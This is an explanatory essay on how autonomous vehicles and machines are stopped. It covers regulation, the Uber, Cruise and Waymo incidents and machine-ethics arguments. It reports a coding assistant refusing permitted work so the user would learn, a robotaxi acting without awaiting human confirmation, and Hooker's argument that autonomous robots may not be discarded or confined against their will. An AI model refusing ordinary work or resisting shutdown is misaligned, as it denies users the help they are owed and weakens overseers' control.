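A driver who wants to stop an ordinary car presses the brake. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must also give way immediately when the driver asks to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, as in the standard's examples of a car in a tight curve and a car in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. In the convoy, the system would move the car out of the line before handing over control.

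Passengers in many driverless taxis and shuttles have no way to drive them. SAE International suggests that passengers in such vehicles might pull an emergency stop lever, after which the system would pull over if there was room or otherwise stop in its path. The lever would let passengers order a stop but not control how the vehicle carries it out. A saw's stop button simply cuts the power, but a person or system must keep steering a vehicle moving at 100 km/h until it is at rest, so an external stop often relies on the driving system that it interrupts.

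Remote staff have several jobs. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, which the standard does not count as automation. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a person gives it information or advice. The standard defines the purpose of this assistance as letting a trip continue. In one example, a vehicle stops by itself because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. It stays stopped until an assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

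Remote staff can also order a stop. California's rules mention a remote driver or assistant who asks the system to reach a minimal risk condition. The table lists the people and systems that can stop a driverless vehicle in California, ordered roughly by how quickly they can act.

| Who orders the stop | By what means | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system | Emergency braking, or a fallback that ends in a minimal risk condition | It has to detect the problem and still be working |
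| The vehicle's own backup, if fitted | A controlled stop in its path | It does not look for a better place |
| A passenger | A request to the system or, in some vehicles, a stop lever | The system chooses where to stop and may delay handing over |
| Remote staff | A request for a minimal risk condition, or an order that immobilises the vehicle | They need a connection and have to know what is happening |
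| Police and firefighters | A call to remote staff, or an override in the vehicle if it has one | Staff may take up to 30 seconds to answer |
| Emergency officials | An electronic message that closes an area | The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet |
| The operator | An instruction to the whole fleet | It depends on the connection to each vehicle |
| The regulator | A restriction, suspension or revocation of the permit | The company has to carry it out |

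### California's rules for emergencies

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on stops ordered by emergency services. The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). They apply to Level 4 and 5 vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which includes ordinary robotaxis.

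A company must staff a telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. An official standing beside the vehicle must be able to reach the same staff within 30 seconds through a voice link. The rules also require remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

Thirty seconds is reasonable for a taxi that has stopped across a fire station's entrance, but it would be too long for one about to hit somebody, since a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time.

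California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a summary of the rules, lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. But the regulation itself requires a vehicle to let police and firefighters immobilise or move it only "if" it has an override system. A company that doesn't install one can apparently comply by providing the voice link and the remote staff.

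Officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles, for example around a fire. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the instruction, not to the vehicles' departure. A vehicle at 50 km/h can travel about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so a taxi some distance from the fire when the official sends the message could reach it before the company tells it to stay away. Halting every vehicle at once would be faster, but some would then block the fire engines.

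All these orders depend on a connection. For vehicles without a driver, the California DMV requires companies to monitor the connection continuously, partly through a redundant network, and to describe what the vehicle can do if the connection fails or deteriorates. The vehicle must also be able to stop without a remote order, since it may need to stop because nobody can reach it.

### Permission to drive, and its withdrawal

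A regulator has to let the vehicle onto the road before any of these stops matters. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

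The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Manufacturers also need a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to validate their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring the vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

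California also asks for a safety case, along with a minimum amount of test driving. According to the California DMV, a company must test ordinary vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Testing over these distances would reveal a system that often stops badly, but much less about failures that occur once in a million miles, so the company has to show by other evidence that its fallback would work.

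Once the vehicles are in service, police who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. The notice does not itself stop any vehicles, but the department can limit how many vehicles a company runs, where and at what hours they run, or require the company to put a person back in each one.

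The California DMV can also suspend or revoke the company's permit. Normally it must give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company may request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but the request does not pause an immediate order. Under the DMV's rules, the company then may not operate the affected vehicles on public streets with the driving system enabled until the department has verified how the company addressed the problem.

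Such an order withdraws permission without switching anything off, which is the distinction Ferreira drew for AI agents. The department cannot directly halt a fleet. The vehicles could physically keep driving, and they stop because their operator obeys the law.

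## What happens when a self-driving vehicle stops too late, or at the wrong moment?

Regulators usually withdraw a company's permission to operate self-driving vehicles only after something has gone wrong on the road. In 2018 a test vehicle in Arizona failed to brake in time and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then drove on with her underneath it. In December 2025 robotaxis in the same city stopped during a power cut and stayed there, blocking the streets.

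These cases show how stopping can fail, but not how often, because investigators study failures and have almost nothing to examine when a stop works. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that Waymo's data show its robotaxis are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, while a CNN investigation found that they disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These findings can both be true because a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance without touching it does not appear in figures on injury crashes.

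### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo approached at about 71 km/h under the control of a driving system that Uber was developing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. The timeline comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

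| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere | Nothing |
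| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The system recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
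| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected her early enough, but the system did not recognize that she was walking steadily across the road, because it discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it.

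When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at 1.8 m/s², about as hard as a driver brakes for a red light. The recorded speeds imply that only about 22 metres were left when the system recognised the emergency. At the hardest braking the police measured on that road, the car would have needed 21 metres to stop, not counting the distance it would have travelled before the brakes engaged.

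Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, though the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if it calculated that doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

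The delay probably mattered less than the slow recognition that came before it. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at around 50 km/h. She would have had a better chance of surviving, but the system had already lost 4.4 seconds in which it could easily have avoided her.

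The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, the equivalent of the factory arm's light beam. It could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one system if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

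That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one the previous autumn and seldom checked the videos of them at work.

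Of the four steps of a halt, detection failed first, then the decision. The brakes worked, although Uber's rules kept the system from using them fully. The main failure was in judging when to use them, and the one person who could have made that judgement was not watching the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend its permission to test there. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 40 km/h, it had changed almost every element of this sequence:

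- The system kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The one-second delay was gone, and the system braked hard even when it could only soften a crash.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system took priority.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

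Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company said that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But it was now testing at low speed on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres, so this does not show that it was wrong to worry about false alarms at 70 km/h.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

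At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering firm Exponent.

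| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The driving system ordered steering and braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over and dragged her along |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the movement |
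| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the vehicle while it was still moving |
| 5.8 | The system responded to the wheel slip and began to slow the vehicle |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Exponent's analysis, even the robotaxi's first stop came too late, and it could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked half a second earlier, as soon as she entered its lane. The system had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that pointed to a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

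The second movement came from a safety rule. Cruise had designed its vehicles to leave the traffic lane after some collisions to reach a minimal risk condition, which makes sense after a minor collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the decision. The system had lost track of where the woman was, it had misidentified the part of the car that hit her, and it was wrong about the car's own position. It therefore treated a person under the wheels as a side impact. A camera on the vehicle's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre.

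A check on the wheels ended the dragging. Like the Perseverance rover's slip limit, it worked without identifying the cause, since the system never detected that someone was trapped. Without it, the robotaxi might have driven on for up to 30 metres. The check still took two seconds to respond to the spinning wheel, and the vehicle took another three to stop.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the vehicle should have waited for its remote staff before moving. The timeline supports him. The robotaxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, and within five seconds people in Arizona could see and hear what had happened. Waiting would have delayed the traffic behind by perhaps half a minute. In Tempe, a one-second pause to check the hazard was dangerous because the car covered almost 19 metres in that time, but a stationary car can usually wait safely.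 Koopman suspects Cruise had a reason to hurry, because critics had attacked it for leaving stranded robotaxis in traffic.

Cruise's vehicle was able to stop and did, but it could not determine that it should stay where it was. Someone outside the vehicle was almost in time to make that decision, but the system did not request help.

The regulators took longer to act, partly because they depended on Cruise for information. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to rely on a full video to show officials what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended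 Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. According to Cruise's own statement, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose that the vehicle had moved again.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also points out that its clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Whatever the motive, the department could not respond to a danger it did not know about. A regulator also has to detect a problem before it can order a stop, and here the company it might have to stop controlled the evidence.

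On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the defect could make a vehicle pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise had already suspended its driverless service. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

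### Robotaxis in a power cut

Cruise's vehicle moved without requesting human approval. Two years later in San Francisco, vehicles belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent requests for human approval and waited too long for a response.

Power failed in San Francisco at about 1:09 p.m. on Saturday, 20 December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). A fire at a substation had cut off around 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a vehicle would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and so many requests arrived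 at once that the staff fell behind.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The fullest figures come from city records that Fast Company examined and GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, summarised in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. Six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven more closed a road at Alamo Square. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation.

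Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The long stops therefore averaged almost two per vehicle in the fleet, and more for each vehicle that was in the city.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10. If the number rises to 30, staff can still keep up. If it rises to 50, the queue grows by 10 vehicles every minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a vehicle joining the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. Long before then, the stationary vehicles will have held up others. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single vehicle, but it fails when one cause triggers requests from hundreds of vehicles at the same time.

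The off-switch game assumes that waiting for a person has no downside, but waiting at a dark junction in the middle of a city caused problems, mostly for other people.

Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake or fire. If some vehicles lost their connection, more remote staff would not have helped them. The public sources don't show how many vehicles were waiting for a response and how many had no connection.

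It was also hard to stop the whole service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on these calls, GSMinfo reports. Even the mayor, Daniel Lurie, could not get through at first. He eventually wrote to one of Waymo's chief executives and demanded that the company suspend the service, which it did. Waymo says only that it paused the service as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The following April, California adopted a rule requiring companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rule directly addresses the difficulty of reaching the company, but answering quickly does not by itself get a stopped car moved.

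Waymo told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Some could not pull over because another robotaxi was in the way. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School suggests that staff may need to free the vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each vehicle as independent.

These vehicles had more than enough power to stop, but they requested confirmation before applying a rule they already had, and the people who were supposed to confirm could not respond in time. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce these requests by giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for police and firefighters.

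Fewer requests for human confirmation give the vehicle more discretion, which caused the harm in the Cruise case. But a dark traffic light is a familiar problem with a known rule, and Waymo's vehicles had already handled thousands of them that day. A collision with something the system cannot identify is much less predictable, and in that case the vehicle should still wait for confirmation. Human confirmation can also be wrong. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports an incident, described by the NTSB, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo to drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing.

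### Stranded again

Waymo's vehicles continued to get stuck in 2026. By late March, police or firefighters had needed to move one during an emergency at least six times in recent months, according to Blasting News. In August 2025, a robotaxi could not get past slow traffic near a roadside fire on a motorway in Redwood City, even with help from remote staff. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. At a hearing on 2 March, the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her city's responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo said it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but gave no numbers.

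On 4 July, about a dozen Waymos became trapped after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes the jam to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some vehicles stood for so long that their batteries ran flat, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (also reported in Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Nobody was hurt. Waymo's roadside crews cleared some vehicles, and tow trucks removed others.

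Keeping the vehicles out of the area beforehand would have helped more than better judgement at the moment of stopping, because by then they had nowhere to go. Once a battery was flat, remote staff could not get the vehicle to pull over. San Francisco now electronically closes zones to robotaxis at some large events, according to GSMinfo. Waymo said it was working to improve its operations during major traffic disruptions.

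Waymo has also halted parts of its service while it corrected the software. After one of its vehicles encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo issued a recall and temporarily suspended service, SlashGear reports. It also paused motorway trips across the United States to improve how its vehicles handle construction zones. In both cases the company stopped sending vehicles into conditions they could not yet handle, so it did not have to rely on a vehicle recognising the danger by itself or a remote assistant answering in time.

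## Does a machine need the power to stop before it can act ethically?

When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, its passenger is safe but the patient may not be. An engineer can treat this as a fault to correct, but somebody also has to decide whose safety the vehicle should protect. Machine ethics is the study of how machines could take such considerations into account themselves. It is a smaller field than AI ethics, which mostly concerns how people should build and use machines.

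### Kinds of ethical machine

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Winfield, Michael and colleagues use his categories in *Machine Ethics* to describe the state of the field. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose behaviour has ethical consequences. Designers build an implicit ethical agent to avoid unethical outcomes, but it does not reason about ethics, whereas an explicit ethical agent does. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, which by Moor's definition requires consciousness, free will and the capacity to have thoughts about things.

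A table saw that brakes when it detects a finger is an implicit ethical agent, and so is a car that brakes by itself before a collision. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* describes the car's braking as a morally significant task delegated to a machine that is not a moral agent. But an implicit ethical agent does not always need the power to stop. A toy robot with motors too weak to hurt a child can be safe without ever having to halt.

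In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof safety catch is low on both, although its design reflects a concern for children. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and very little moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical questions may be more sensitive, but it has little autonomy because the doctor decides. The worrying machines have much more autonomy than sensitivity. The ability to stop can partly compensate, because a machine that cannot judge a situation can halt and leave the judgement to somebody else.

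In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. Some of these robots work by refraining from an action. One guards a prisoner of war who attacks it, and must choose whether to hit back. Another listens to a patient and a health adviser and speaks up when, for example, the adviser proposes a medicine the patient has reacted to before.

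Winfield and colleagues give the example of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who pulls her back does something good, but a robot that could only halt could not prevent her fall. The power to stop is therefore not enough for a machine to act ethically.

Even a program that only gives advice may have to decide when to stop. GenEth, another of the five systems, learned ethical principles from examples. Its designers, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, asked five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions in several areas. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested question was whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind.

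### Constrain the machine, or give it reasons?

How to make an autonomous machine ethical depends on what "autonomous" means. If it refers to operational autonomy, the danger is that the machine will choose a harmful way to do its task. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) imagine a care robot that makes dinner by putting its owner's cat in the microwave. The robot's designers have to rule out such methods, for instance by listing forbidden actions or adding a device that halts the robot before it carries one out.

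If autonomy means generating its own goals, giving a machine a list of forbidden means is not enough, because the goal itself may be harmful. Designers then have to limit which goals it can adopt and have a stronger reason to keep an external stop. If autonomy means acting on principles the machine adopts for reasons, constraints do not seem to address what makes its actions ethical. A robot that spares a cat only because something blocks its arm is not acting on a principle. To be ethical in this sense, a machine has to be able to form and test reasons.

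Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, objects that hard-wiring ethical rules into a machine contradicts the idea that it is autonomous, and that such rules leave it helpless when every available action breaks one of them. The second objection is a good one, but the first confuses two senses of autonomy. A robotaxi that cannot choose to run people over still chooses its lane and speed, so it keeps its operational autonomy.

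Some designers instead let machines learn how to behave by watching people. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives two examples. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right because the pedestrians around it did. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned to send racist and misogynistic messages from Twitter users who sent them to it. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can infer what is right merely from what people do. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians. Tay had no principle that would have given it a reason to stop, so it continued until Microsoft ended the experiment.

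### Hooker's argument

Hooker (2018), in an earlier paper also called *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that machines with the third kind of autonomy would be ethical by their nature. An autonomous action, in his sense, is behaviour that people can explain both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup can be explained only by their physical causes. But somebody who holds his breath to cure his hiccups has a reason, even if it is a poor one.

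Hooker and Kim set out the argument in four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which assumes that if a reason justifies my action, it justifies the same action for everyone else to whom the reason applies. Suppose I lie because it is convenient to deceive people. I am then endorsing this policy for everyone. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and my lie could not achieve the deception that was my reason for telling it.

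The rule allows some lies. Hooker and Kim discuss the office workers in Amsterdam who told the police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, in order to keep the hiding place secret. If everyone lied for that reason, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still would not learn the hiding place, so the rule allows this lie.

Hooker derives respect for other agents' autonomy in a similar way. If I override your decisions for certain reasons, I accept that you may override mine for the same reasons. I would then be deciding not to do what I decide to do, which is a contradiction. Hooker therefore expects that truly autonomous machines would not oppress people.

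The problem with Hooker's argument is its use of the word "explain". A fraudster lies to pensioners because he wants their money, and a detective would regard that as a complete explanation. His reason may fail as a policy for everybody, but it still explains his behaviour. Hooker has to maintain that the fraud was mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and not an action, even though it took months of careful planning. He could reply that "action" is a technical term, but then a machine could plan a fraud just as competently without being autonomous in this technical sense, and its victims would lose as much money. Hooker's argument may help an engineer decide which ethical tests to build into a machine, but it does not show that an intelligent machine will pass them.

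### The unseen car

Hooker thinks it is possible to interfere with someone's action and still respect her autonomy, because decisions are conditional. A person who steps into the road to catch a bus has an action plan roughly like this: if I want to catch the bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are coming, I will cross. Suppose she does not see an oncoming car or hear a bystander's shout, so he drags her back by force. He has not violated her autonomy, because she never decided to cross in front of a car.

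Interference violates an agent's autonomy when the person interfering, if rational, must believe that it is inconsistent with the agent's ethical action plan. Hooker adds that preventing unethical behaviour does not violate anyone's autonomy, as long as the interference prevents nothing else. By this test, grabbing a mugger's arm is acceptable, but tying up someone who is about to lie on a tax form is not, because it also prevents many innocent things she might do that afternoon.

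Conditional plans also explain why an agent that acts on reasons must be able to abandon what it is doing. If the car appears when the woman is already in the road, her plan no longer gives her a reason to keep walking. She needs the power to abandon it, which here means jumping back, because standing still would be the worst thing she could do.

Whether switching off a machine would pass Hooker's test depends on the reason for doing it. Suppose a robotaxi were an agent in his sense and were driving towards a pedestrian it had not detected. An employee who stopped it remotely would be like the bystander, since the taxi's plan was presumably to drive on only if the road was clear.

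Hooker gives the example of a household robot that mops the kitchen, cleans the toilet and wrecks the living-room furniture in between. Its owner can install a fix that aborts the sequence whenever the robot starts on the furniture, which leaves it free to mop. An off-switch would stop the mopping too. Hooker still allows the owner to power the robot down for repair if it consents. He thinks the robot may even have a duty to undergo repair so that it can do its work, and he concludes that a fully autonomous robot would consent.

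That conclusion bases the robot's consent on what a perfectly rational robot would agree to, but the owner decides what counts as a repair. An owner who found the robot's honesty inconvenient could call removing that honesty a repair. Hooker could answer that the robot would have no reason to agree to losing an ethical principle, but someone other than the owner would then have to judge the case.

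Throwing the robot away fails the test, even if it is obsolete and occasionally misbehaves, because ending an agent is inconsistent with every plan it has. Locking it in a cupboard against its will during a holiday also fails if it has behaved properly. Hooker accepts that people could end up with a growing number of old machines they are not allowed to discard.

A designer might try to avoid these problems by adding a condition to every plan: continue unless an authorised person says stop. An authorised stop could then never conflict with the machine's plans. Hooker would presumably count such a machine as autonomous, because he thinks designers may choose a machine's reasons in advance, much as nature and society do for people. But the same reasoning would excuse parents who raised a child to want only to obey. The condition also needs exceptions, because a care robot told to stop while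 lifting a patient should lower him first.

### Does any machine act on reasons?

These duties to machines apply only if a machine is an agent in Hooker's sense, and nobody has shown that one is. His 2018 paper sets a fairly relaxed standard. If a robot fails to wash the dishes, its owner can ask why, and the robot might answer that its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely have such conversations and the reasons make sense of the robot's behaviour, he may regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

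A language-model agent can already hold that kind of conversation, but the reason it gives may not be why it acted. Suppose the household robot skipped the dishes because a faulty camera missed them, and then made up the story about rust. The owner could test this by rustproofing the joints and leaving the camera alone. If the robot still ignores the dishes, rust was not the reason.

Hooker and Kim set a stricter standard in 2019. In their view, the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. An autonomous machine would have to produce reasons, form plans from them and check the plans against ethical principles. It would also have to state its reasons at the right level of generality. Their example is a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction for each route and hour on which it may use its siren for non-urgent patients. Each instruction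 looks harmless because it applies so rarely. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, other drivers would ignore sirens.

Hooker and Kim call building such a machine "an extremely daunting challenge", and think it may succeed only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. In the meantime, they sensibly recommend applying the ethical principles to the designers. Hooker's argument is therefore no reason to remove the off-switch from existing machines, because people cannot rely on a machine's reasons to stop it until they know that those reasons govern what it does.

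### Machines that refuse

A machine that must carry out every command is only as ethical as the person giving the command. Robotics researchers Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built small robots that can refuse instructions. In their 2015 paper, whose title begins *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, a robot checks five things before it accepts an instruction: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is able to, whether it can do it now, whether the speaker has the standing to ask, and whether the task would break a rule.

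In one demonstration, a person told a robot on a table to walk forward, and it declined because nothing would support it beyond the edge. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. Without the ability to refuse, the robot would have fallen off, but a rigid refusal would have ignored a change that made the command acceptable. Walking was only sensible if the promise was true, however. A robot that believes every assurance is nearly as easy to misuse as one that obeys every order, so refusing well also involves judging whom to trust.

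Winfield and colleagues classify this robot as implicitly ethical because it avoids harm only to itself, although it does so by reasoning about what is obligatory and permissible. The same method could protect people if the robot could recognise when a command would hurt them. That is harder than recognising a danger to itself, because a visitor's frailty is harder to detect than the edge of a table.

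In August 2025, Anthropic gave its language models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat applications. The company intended this for rare cases of persistent abuse, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving minors. The model could end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or if the user asked. The user could start a new conversation immediately.

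The models could already decline a request, but ending the conversation added a stop that the user could not reverse within the same exchange. As with the robot on the table, the main purpose was to protect the machine. Anthropic wanted a precaution in case the models have welfare that abuse could harm, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. It also told the models not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. Such a user might need the conversation to continue.

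A machine can also refuse foolishly, and refusal is part of ethical behaviour only when the machine refuses the right things. In March 2025, a coding assistant stopped writing code for a user, saying he would learn less if it did his work. A teacher might give that reason, but the user had not asked to be taught.

### When a car takes the wheel

A machine sometimes has to stop a person. Narayanan studied when a car may take control from its driver and when it should hand control back. His program weighs the danger of the situation against the driver's autonomy.

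It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, "the speed is high-risk" has a truth value of 0 up to 40 mph, which rises steadily to 1 at 80 mph, so it is 0.5 at 60 mph. Two other sensors rate the danger from the distance to the car in front and from the car's position in its lane, on scales up to 10. One rule favours taking control if distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, and another favours leaving the driver in control if all three are low-risk. A rule counts only as strongly as its least true condition. The table applies Narayanan's published settings to four invented situations.

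| Situation | Distance reading | Lane reading | Speed | Support for taking control | Support for leaving the driver in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely and drifting out of the lane | 9 | 9 | 80 mph | 1 | 0 |
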